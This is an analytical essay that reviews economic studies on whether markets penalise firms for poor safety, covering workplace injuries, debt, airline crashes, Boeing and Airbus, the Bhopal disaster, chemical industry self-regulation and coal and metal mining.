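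Inspected firms and their insurers saved about $6,600 a year in compensation costs, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's testimony raises this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by adding $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of direct costs. Those multiples come from a survey of business executives, so they are much less certain than the direct savings. A firm's share of the savings depends on how its insurer sets premiums. The study did not measure what firms spent fixing hazards, but if the cost had been crippling, more of them would probably have closed.

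Injury costs at the Californian firms averaged $25,253 a year, and the firms had an average of 34 employees. At the same cost per worker, a firm with 100 employees would have claims of about $19,000 a quarter. The $9 million threshold from Oregon is nearly 500 times that, so it is probably just the point where a fitted curve turns, far above the claims of almost any real firm of that size.

California's results are compatible with Oregon's. A 9% drop in injuries is modest, and even a real effect on survival would be hard to detect among about 40 closures. The inspections also enforced a legal minimum, so the results don't show what happens to a firm that goes well beyond it.

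Whether safety pays may depend on which hazard a firm removes. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, studied US plants that received their first surprise inspection between 2000 and 2015, matching 3,600 plants that were fined with similar plants that were not. About 1% of plants close in a typical year. Fines below $100 per worker reduced the closure rate by 0.5 percentage points, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Higher fines raised the closure rate by an average of 0.7 points over the years after inspection, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.16).

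Watson attributes this to managers misjudging which precautions are profitable. Protecting workers from lead often requires little more than washing contaminated clothes, and it saves the firm sick days and compensation claims, so an inspector who orders such precautions may benefit the firm. Protecting workers from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive ventilation and monitoring to prevent rare harm. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride. But the size of a fine also reflects how dangerous a plant was, so heavily fined plants may have had other problems that matching did not remove.

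Workers may punish dangerous employers too. Watson found that plants with high fines had to pay new employees 4.4% more, and that differences in the workers' ability did not explain the gap.

### How money affects safety

Any link between safety and survival may arise partly because a firm's finances affect its safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces to their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work rose by 6.5%. Injuries rose with debt from the previous two years but were unrelated to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

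Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in oil prices. Injury rates generally fell at firms that gained cash and rose at firms that lost it, especially at firms with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a firm's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

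Cutting safety spending can save a firm a lot of money right away. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements from 2001 to 2010, or 7% of its total income.

Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for ordinary employees got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control. An older study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. But Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule.

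Profitable firms may also cut back on safety if they are about to disappoint investors. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that firms that just met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. The likely reason is that managers close to the target gave employees more work and spent less on training and maintenance, New Equipment Digest reports.

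Good management could also make a firm both safer and more valuable. In *Nothing to fear*, Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues found that US firms with a stronger corporate culture had fewer injuries and spent more on safety. Earlier research had linked the same measure of culture to higher firm value. The measure is based on how executives talk to analysts about values such as teamwork and integrity, so it captures general culture, or at least talk about it, more than safety culture. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower firm value, but they could not rule out other explanations.

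### Which firms does the market remove?

These financial effects bias comparisons between firms in opposite directions. Indebted firms have more injuries and are more likely to fail, which makes safety appear to help survival even if it has no effect. Busy firms also have more injuries but are less likely to fail, which makes safety appear to hurt survival. The first bias may have contributed to the results in France and Majorca, and the second to the result in Oregon.

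If the Oregon result reflected cause and effect, selection could work quickly. Suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of careful firms, which last 10 years on average, and careless ones, which last 15.6. If no new firms enter, careless firms will make up about 59% of the survivors after ten years. But that 56% difference in lifespan was the largest in the study, and new firms do enter. Young firms are the most likely to fail after costly claims, so selection could remove careless firms while they are young and then protect the ones that grow large.

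None of this evidence suggests that competition reliably drives large, careless employers out of business. The Oregon evidence gives some reason to suspect that competition favours them, though much less than the headline figure implies. There is stronger evidence that firms adapt without being replaced by competitors. Californian firms became safer after a single inspection, and American firms became more dangerous when they ran short of cash.

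## Do travellers, airlines and investors punish unsafe carriers and planemakers?

Aviation is a good place to look for a market penalty, because a crash can kill an airline's own customers and is widely reported. The data are also unusually good, since US investigators record every serious accident and even privately owned airlines have to disclose their finances. However, low profits may themselves lead to crashes, which complicates the analysis.

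### Do profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. In Rose's model, an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is its number of departures multiplied by an accident rate. That rate depends on the airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, its experience, the length of its flights and other conditions. Using the previous year's margin keeps the cost of a crash out of the profit figure used to explain it.

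A rise of 5 percentage points in the margin, say from 5% to 10%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. Both figures are imprecise, and the first narrowly misses statistical significance.

Good management might explain both the profits and the safety, so Rose also compared each airline with its own average over the years. The link between profits and safety should have disappeared if lasting differences in management explained it, but it became stronger. A change of managers could still have altered both at a particular airline.

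The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 10% to 13% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this is because they can raise money more easily in a bad year, or because regulators watch them more closely.

An earlier study by Devra Golbe found no significant link between profitability and accidents, and its estimate was in the opposite direction, with more profitable airlines having slightly more accidents. But the study covered only 11 airlines over two four-year periods between 1963 and 1970. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged one fatal accident every six years, so a study as small as Golbe's could easily miss a real effect.

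Later results are mixed. Savage describes a study of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 whose results closely matched Rose's, and a study of 120 Canadian airlines whose results partly contradicted hers. Among the smaller Canadian airlines, those with higher margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Some airlines may have raised their margins by spending less on maintenance.

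Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, has an explanation for these contradictions. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, BYU reports. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal without realising it. If he is right, a study that tests for a straight-line relationship could find that profits help safety, hurt it or make no difference, depending on how close its airlines were to their targets.

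Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, looked at pressures that affect every airline at once. Between 1990 and 2014, a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8% to 9% rise in US accidents, or about one more accident every two months. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules when fuel prices and interest rates rose, which suggests managers were skimping on safety. But the fuel result appears only with a three-month delay, so it could be a coincidence. The results for interest rates and stock-market volatility depended less on the length of the delay.

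### What does a crash cost an airline?

Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but cannot insure against losing customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman measured the fall in share prices and the loss of traffic after fatal US accidents.

In the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. The average loss was $12 million in 1990 prices, according to Rose's review. If such a crash killed 60 people, the airline's owners would lose $200,000 for each death.

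Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by cause. After 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airlines' shares fell 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. After 22 crashes where the airline was not at fault, the estimated falls were about half as large, but the estimates were very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish an airline only if it is to blame. Rose is less sure, because a statistical test could not rule out that the falls were the same size in both groups.

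Higher insurance costs accounted for a third to a half of the fall in an airline's share value after a pilot-error crash. Over the five years after the crash, the airline paid extra liability premiums worth about 90% of one year's pre-crash premium, an average of about 18% a year. Together with the higher cost of insuring its aircraft, this came to about $10 million.

Insurers charge airlines more after a crash, but they may do little to reward care before one. Moses and Savage (1990) note in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that premiums usually follow the whole industry's record rather than each airline's. An airline that cuts maintenance may therefore pay no more for insurance until it crashes.

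Passengers avoided airlines only briefly after crashes, if at all. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of traffic after crashes before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airline lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months, and even this loss was barely distinguishable from zero. A study in Taiwan found a larger loss, about 22% of an airline's traffic for two and a half months.

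The American traffic figures are hard to reconcile with the share prices. They imply an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the fall in share value, and most of that would be lost profit because an airline saves little in the short run by carrying fewer passengers. The airlines that lost the most revenue also did not tend to have the largest falls in their share prices. The estimate of lost traffic is based on only 13 crashes and may be too high.

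Managers may not learn much from share prices either. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline share prices after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading. They concluded that these losses give airlines no direct reason to become safer.

Reputation may still have an effect even though the penalties are small. As Rose points out, passengers have reason to avoid an airline after a crash only if they learn something new from it. Suppose half of all airlines are 20% more dangerous than the other half. A crash then raises the chance that an airline is one of the dangerous ones from 50% to about 55%, and a sensible passenger would hardly react. Airlines might still expect a much harsher reaction if passengers discovered that they had been cutting corners on safety, and this threat could keep them careful. But the data would look the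 same if passengers ignored safety.

### Do careful rivals gain?

If passengers switch airlines after a crash, rivals on the same routes should benefit. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) compared how other airlines' share prices responded to crashes, based on how much their routes overlapped with the crashed airline's. Airlines with more overlap did better. But crashes also hurt other airlines in general, probably because some people decided to fly less.

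The balance between the two effects may depend on how many people die. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters.

Passenger numbers show less evidence that travellers switch airlines after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that other airlines gained perhaps 1% more traffic for a month after the eight deadliest accidents they studied from 1978 onwards. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers 1984 to 1997, found that passengers did not switch between large airlines after a crash. Small airlines lost passengers when a large airline crashed, but when another small airline crashed, they raised their fares and seem to have benefited.

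A careful large airline therefore can't count on winning many customers when a careless rival crashes.

### Why don't airlines compete on safety?

An airline that spent more on safety than its rivals would have to convince passengers that it was safer, which Savage thinks would be difficult. Crashes are too rare to reveal the difference, and their causes are often so odd that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. Records of engine shutdowns or pilot errors would be more useful, but they are hard to obtain and interpret. Even safety professionals don't know how much a given amount of training or maintenance improves safety, partly because most accidents happen only when several defences fail at once.

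Advertising doesn't solve the problem. Airlines consider it unseemly to boast about having fewer crashes than a competitor, and mentioning crashes may put people off flying. At most, an airline might hint at its safety by advertising its mechanics' experience. Airlines can more easily compete on schedules, legroom and frequent-flyer schemes, which passengers can compare for themselves.

Poor service might be a sign to passengers of poor safety, but not a reliable one. Researchers found that among 21 regional US airlines, those with more service complaints also had more safety problems. They found no such link among nine major airlines.

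This leaves airlines with little reason to exceed the usual standard of safety, and some temptation to fall below it while charging the same fares. Government rules limit how far they can fall. Savage suspects that passengers can also recognise a "notorious" airline, even if they cannot rank the ordinary ones. But he notes that nobody has properly studied how an airline gets such a reputation.

Differences between countries are much larger. Arnold Barnett calculated that from 2000 to 2007 the risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditionally rich countries, 1 in 2 million for those from newly industrialised countries and 1 in 800,000 for those from the rest of the developing world. Some of these airlines compete on the same intercontinental routes. Savage suggests studying fares on those routes to see whether passengers will pay for safety.

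### ValuJet and other new airlines

New airlines may fall below the usual safety standard as much from inexperience as from greed. Barnett and Mary Higgins found that from 1979 to 1986 the risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 870,000 at 19 new US airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million at established ones. Most of the 19 had gone out of business by 1991, according to Rose. Competition removed them, but crashes cannot explain most of the closures, because only three of the new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one crash each.

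ValuJet is the best-known case of a new airline that did become notorious. It began flying from Atlanta in 1993, grew quickly by offering very low fares and became one of the most profitable US airlines for its size. Contractors did much of its maintenance. On 11 May 1996 one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor's staff had packed old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, without the required safety caps, and ValuJet had loaded them into the hold. Investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

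Three months before the crash, FAA staff suggested in an internal memo, unknown to passengers, that the agency reconsider ValuJet's certification. The FAA grounded ValuJet in June 1996, and the airline did not fly again until the end of September. In 1997 ValuJet bought the parent company of AirTran, a smaller airline, and took the AirTran name. Southwest Airlines bought the company in 2011.

The crash and shutdown cost ValuJet far more than a typical crash costs an airline. But because the FAA intervened, we can't know how many passengers would have stayed away if the airline had kept flying. The change of name suggests that managers expected many to do so. Akerlof described how a brand name lets customers retaliate against poor quality. A firm can weaken that threat by changing its name, as ValuJet did while keeping its aircraft.

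ValuJet's earlier profits are also a reason not to read too much into Rose's results, since a profitable airline can still be careless about safety.

Air Florida may be a clearer case of a market penalty. One of its planes crashed into the Potomac River in Washington in 1982. According to *Crashing for Dollars?*, a Reason opinion piece arguing that competition makes flying safer, the airline never recovered from the bad publicity and another carrier eventually absorbed it. But the US was in recession that year, so the crash was probably not the only cause of the airline's decline.

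### Planemakers and the DC-10

Planemakers sell to airlines, which know much more about aircraft than passengers do. If passengers' ignorance protects careless airlines, careless planemakers should face a stronger penalty.

The classic test is the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago on 25 May 1979, which killed 273 people. Shares in the plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of their value, or roughly $100 million, in the first four days. They fell another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10 indefinitely, then recovered somewhat after evidence emerged that poor maintenance was the likely cause of the crash. Estimates of the overall loss range from 22% to nothing, depending on the method and the dates used.

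The grounding also hurt the airlines that flew the DC-10. American's shares fell by 5.3% on the news and those of other DC-10 operators by 2.9%, while shares in airlines without DC-10s did not react.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied a wider set of fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft itself. The manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million. Chalk argued that the market must have imposed some of this penalty, because lawsuits and regulation could not explain all of it.

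Rose finds Chalk's evidence unconvincing. His average loss covers only 19 accidents and depends heavily on the 1979 DC-10 crash, and his data show no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. In 1979, investors may have been reacting to the possibility that the FAA would make McDonnell Douglas redesign the DC-10 before selling any more. The Sioux City crash ten years later had almost no effect on the company's share price, although early reports blamed the aircraft's hydraulic design.

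Passengers' reactions are unlikely to explain the manufacturer's losses. A study of 18 routes found that DC-10 flights did not systematically lose passengers in the six months after the Chicago crash. In the first two weeks after the Sioux City crash, about a third of the people who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. By the eighth week, bookings were within 10% of their usual level, and airlines do not seem to have cut fares to achieve this.

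### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) cite the argument that McDonnell Douglas's focus on costs displaced Boeing's engineering culture after the two companies merged in 1997. They also describe how pressure to match Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule of its own 737 MAX. This account of Boeing's culture is an inference, but the failures that followed are well documented.

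Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, as regulators around the world began to ground the aircraft. The FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines. As with the DC-10, regulators' action made the financial loss much larger than the loss of confidence alone would have.

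On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's abnormal return over three trading days around the accident was −6.0%, while Airbus's was +4.4%. Over seven trading days the figures were −11.0% and +8.5%. Investors evidently expected Airbus to benefit from Boeing's trouble.

Cró and colleagues report the same pattern on average across eight events involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. That average is less reliable than the result for the door plug. Four of the events happened between 1 and 11 March, so their seven-day windows overlap and the average counts some losses more than once. The 7.4% gain for the Brazilian planemaker Embraer after an open cargo door incident on 1 March is more likely due to American Airlines ordering 90 Embraer jets on 4 March. The same order included 85 Boeing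 737 MAXs, two months after the door plug blew out.

The eight events had no significant average effect on the value of 55 listed airlines, but airlines with mainly Boeing fleets lost value and those with few or no Boeings gained. Some of this may reflect expected delays and inspections more than nervous passengers. Ryanair, for example, had to cut planned flights because about 30% of the Boeing aircraft it expected were delayed.

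The table compares Boeing and Airbus before and after these accidents.

| | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft delivered, 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| Aircraft delivered, 2019 | 380 | 863 |
| Aircraft delivered, 2025 | 600 | 793 |
| Net orders, 2025 | 1,173 | 889 |

Boeing's share of combined Boeing and Airbus deliveries fell from half in 2018 to 43% in 2025. Yet it won 57% of their net orders in 2025, so it was losing revenue more because it could not build enough aircraft than because airlines refused to buy them. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so orders bring in little money until Boeing delivers the aircraft.

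The pattern continued in 2026. Boeing delivered 524 aircraft in the first ten months, about 6% more than a year earlier, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). It took 165 orders in October, 150 of them for the 737 MAX, and had no cancellations. By the end of September, Boeing had delivered about 475 aircraft and Airbus 547, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026*. The gap will probably widen by the end of the year. Airbus had delivered 710 aircraft by the end of November and needed to deliver a record 160 in December to reach its target, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

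### Why do airlines still buy from Boeing?

Airlines that want large jets have almost no alternative to Boeing and Airbus. Airbus has orders for more than 8,000 aircraft, which would take over ten years to build at its 2025 rate. An airline that rejected Boeing would have to join the end of that queue. It might also have to retrain its pilots and mechanics, which is especially expensive for low-cost airlines that save money by flying a single type of aircraft.

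Boeing also has an order backlog of about ten years, so many airlines that ordered in 2025 will not receive their aircraft until the 2030s. Their orders may reflect confidence that Boeing will have fixed its problems by then more than satisfaction with how it builds aircraft now.

Politics also helped Boeing win orders. In May 2025 Qatar Airways agreed to buy up to 210 Boeing aircraft at a ceremony with President Trump and Qatar's emir. That August, Korean Air announced plans to buy 103 during the South Korean president's visit to Washington. The US government was pressing its trading partners to buy more American goods at the time. Both airlines already flew Boeings and might have ordered more anyway, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

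Regulators have probably had more influence than customers on how much Boeing sells. An FAA audit of 737 MAX production after the door-plug accident found failures in 33 of 89 tests. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving its quality control. It also limited production to 38 of the aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. A strike in 2024 and parts shortages also held Boeing back, so safety failures caused only part of the shortfall.

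Airlines can judge an aircraft far better than their passengers can, but they can punish its maker only if another company has aircraft to sell them. Airbus was already struggling to build the aircraft it had sold, so it could not have taken much more of Boeing's business in these years even if every airline had wanted to switch.

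## Do chemical and mining companies pay for their accidents?

Unlike passengers who choose an unsafe airline, a factory that buys chlorine or a power station that buys coal runs no extra risk by choosing a dangerous supplier, because the people in danger are the supplier's workers and neighbours. Buyers also can't tell from the product how safely it was produced, since coal burns the same however many miners were hurt digging it.

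These industries are therefore a hard test of whether markets punish carelessness. Because customers impose almost no penalty, a firm's losses have to come from damage to its own plant, fines, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums, or higher wages for dangerous jobs. The change in a firm's share price after an accident gives some idea of how large investors expect those losses to be.

### How much does an explosion cost shareholders?

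Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries worldwide between 1990 and 2005. A quarter of them released toxic substances. The companies' shares lost 1.3% on average over the next two days. US airlines lost about the same after fatal crashes (1.5% over two days), although half of the explosions killed or seriously injured no one, and none gave customers reason to fear for their own safety.

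Shareholders lost more when an accident did more harm. Each death or serious injury added $164 million to the loss, and a toxic release added about $1 billion. American air crashes cost airlines' shareholders roughly $200,000 per death. Much of that difference probably reflects the size of the companies, since a 1.3% fall in the value of a $50 billion oil company is $650 million. The explosions that kill the most people also tend to wreck the most equipment and stop production for longest, so the $164 million can't be attributed to the casualties alone.

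Losses kept growing after toxic releases. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard (2010) report in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* that six months after an accident, companies that had released something toxic had lost about 12% more than the others. They suggest that investors underestimated the loss at first because they knew little about the legal consequences. If so, a study that covers only the first few days will miss most of the cost of pollution. But only about 16 of the explosions released anything toxic, and unrelated news also moves share prices over six months, so the 12% is much less certain than the 1.3%.

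Companies with bad environmental and safety records lost more than others. This is the closest the study comes to finding a penalty for carelessness and not just for accidents. Investors may expect courts and regulators to be harsher on a repeat offender, or another accident may convince them that the earlier ones were not bad luck.

Careful companies can't count on benefiting from a rival's accident. Corbet and colleagues (2015) found in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?* that competitors' shares fell after US chemical disasters with ten or more deaths and injuries, but could rise after smaller accidents. Airlines' shares followed a similar pattern.

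### Union Carbide after Bhopal

The accident at Bhopal, India, seemed more likely than any other to destroy a large chemical company. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant there. It killed at least 2,000 people within days and thousands more over the following years. Union Carbide, an American chemical group, held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant.

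Union Carbide's shares lost about 30% in the month after the Bhopal gas leak, after adjusting for market movements, according to research that Laguna and Capelle-Blancard cite. The loss was around $1 billion for a company worth roughly $3.4 billion. India's government sued for more than $3 billion. In 1986 an American judge sent the case to India, where courts usually awarded much smaller damages, and in February 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million. Indian authorities eventually recognised more than 570,000 victims, so the settlement came to about $800 each.

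The settlement cost shareholders little. Insurance and money the company had already set aside covered most of it. It reduced 1988 profits by 43 cents a share, or about 8%, and Union Carbide still earned $4.88 a share, the most in its history. India's government later asked for more compensation, but the country's Supreme Court refused in 2023. Union Carbide was protected by how little the legal system made it pay for the harm. It could have paid much more than $470 million, so it was not judgment-proof.

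Yet the company shrank drastically over the following years. In December 1985 GAF, a much smaller chemical company that had already bought about a tenth of Union Carbide's shares, offered $68 each for the rest, and later $78. Union Carbide fought off the takeover by buying back 55% of its shares for $85 each in cash and debt. To pay for this, it sold its best-known consumer businesses in 1986, including Eveready batteries, Glad bags and Prestone antifreeze. It spun off its industrial gases business in 1992. In 1999 Dow Chemical agreed to buy what was left, and it completed the purchase in 2001. By then Union Carbide had about 12,000 employees, compared with 98,000 in 1984.

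These events are weak evidence of a delayed punishment for Bhopal. The accident made the company cheaper to buy, at least for a while, but takeovers of this kind were common in the 1980s, and Union Carbide was an obvious target because its profits had been disappointing and it owned brands that other companies wanted. It had to sell those brands because of the debt it took on to buy back shares. Its shareholders also gained from the takeover fight, since even GAF's first offer was far above the price of about $49 before the accident. Dow bought the company 15 years later, during a wave of mergers among chemical companies, and there is little reason to attribute the purchase to the leak.

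Union Carbide sold its pesticide business to the French group Rhône-Poulenc, along with a plant in Institute, West Virginia, that also used methyl isocyanate. The plant kept using this hazardous chemical under a series of owners until 2011.

### Did Responsible Care make its members cleaner?

Bhopal also damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that the public, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the main US trade association responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices, and requiring all its members to adopt it.

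The programme listed what companies had to manage but set no performance targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had never done so over a failure to meet the requirements.

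King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data on about 3,600 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to tell the government how much of each toxic chemical they released, and King and Lenox gave more weight to the more poisonous ones. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. Companies whose plants released more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were large companies, well-known companies and companies that made mainly chemicals.

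A famous company has a reason to join the industry association, because it loses the most when the industry's reputation suffers. A dirty company may join for protection. It is more likely to face lawsuits, inspectors and protesters, and after an accident it can cite its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice. It also has more to learn from other members. Outsiders can see whether a company is a member but not how it behaves, so membership makes good and bad companies look alike. This is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality again, and an association that never expels anyone can't easily solve it.

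Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what King and Lenox predicted for similar plants. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each company or plant with itself over time, but this was a weak test because so few joined or left during the period. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so members were improving too, but King and Lenox found no sign that joining had made them improve faster.

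These comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. They might join because they expect trouble reducing pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would also enter the programme, even though nothing had changed at that plant. Using such differences among 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

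The exact figure is doubtful. The method assumes that learning to clean up one plant doesn't make it cheaper for a company to clean up another. An earlier version with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size in some analyses and no clear change in others. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

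### Did it make them safer?

Members seem to have had fewer accidents, even though they were no cleaner. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 when they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme.

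The larger estimate looks doubtful. The same paper estimates that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in a narrower group, process accidents and those that involved breaches of the programme's codes. It is hard to see how a programme could prevent more accidents of some kinds than of all kinds. The smaller estimate is more believable and still substantial. It amounts to a reduction of about 15% if plants would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 a year, as the 69% figure implies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year.

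The programme reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow good advice on preventing one even if nobody enforces it. Routine emissions mainly harm the neighbours, so reducing them costs the company money and brings it little in return unless a regulator or a court makes it pay.

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no significant effect on accidents. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) found no significant average effect on emissions at 821 plants either. Perhaps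 the auditors mostly checked that companies had the right procedures, which is easier than checking whether the procedures work. America's nuclear operators had more success inspecting one another, but they were backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

The same trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the drop is weak evidence that the programme works.

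### Do profitable mines have fewer injuries?

In US underground coal mining, the rate of fatal injuries has been about six times the rate for private industry as a whole. *Profitability and occupational injuries in U.S. underground coal mines* (Asfaw, Mark and Pana-Cryan, 2012) covers 1,407 of these mines, which reported 87,080 injuries, 317 of them fatal, between 1992 and 2008. Mines with 10% more revenue per hour worked had 0.9% fewer injuries and 1.6% fewer of the most serious ones.

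These effects become large because the tenth of mines with the highest revenue per hour earned about six times as much per hour as the lowest tenth. The lowest tenth had a predicted 0.94 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, compared with 0.60 in the highest tenth, a difference of over 50%. Revenue alone doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since by the study's own estimate a sixfold difference in revenue should make serious injuries only about 36% more common in the lowest tenth. The rest presumably comes from other differences, such as the mines' age and mining methods.

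Revenue per hour is also a poor substitute for profit. Asfaw and colleagues used it because they had no data on most of the mines' costs. A mine with a thick, stable seam of coal may produce more per hour and be safer to work in, whatever its managers do. The study also did not adjust for the year. Injury rates fell by 3% to 5% a year over the period while revenue per hour rose by about 2.6% a year, so part of the link may arise because both were changing over time. Asfaw and colleagues say they could not establish that profits cause safety, since good managers might produce both.

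Their results on trade unions show that injury counts can be misleading. Unionised mines reported about 13% more injuries than other mines but slightly fewer serious ones, though the difference in serious injuries was not statistically significant. Unionised miners are probably less afraid to report a minor injury.

Higher prices can make a mine more profitable and more dangerous at once. Charles and colleagues, who found that injuries in US metal mines rise with metal prices, explain this with a model in which a company chooses its output and safety equipment to maximise

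pq − κA − RE

Here p is the price of the metal, q is the amount the mine produces, A is the number of accidents, κ is what each accident costs the company, E is the amount of safety equipment and R is the cost of financing it. When p rises, production becomes more valuable, so the mine works faster and spends less time on training, and both cause accidents. But the company can also finance safety equipment more cheaply, and the equipment prevents accidents. The company counts only κ, which includes higher wages and insurance premiums but not the harm that injured miners bear themselves.

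The pressure to produce was the stronger of these two effects. A 10% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker and 1.3% more violations of safety and health rules. Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the price of another metal rose, the parent had more money but the first mine had no new reason to speed up production, and its injury rate fell. This finding is better evidence than the coal study for the idea that money itself makes mines safer, because global metal prices don't depend on how well a particular mine is managed.

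### How much output does safety cost?

In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015), Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied US coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. Such a disaster can make accidents more expensive for every mine nearby by bringing stricter inspections and public attention, but it doesn't change their coal seams. In the second year after a disaster, productivity at these mines was 11% lower, and their accident rates were 18% to 80% lower, depending on the type of accident.

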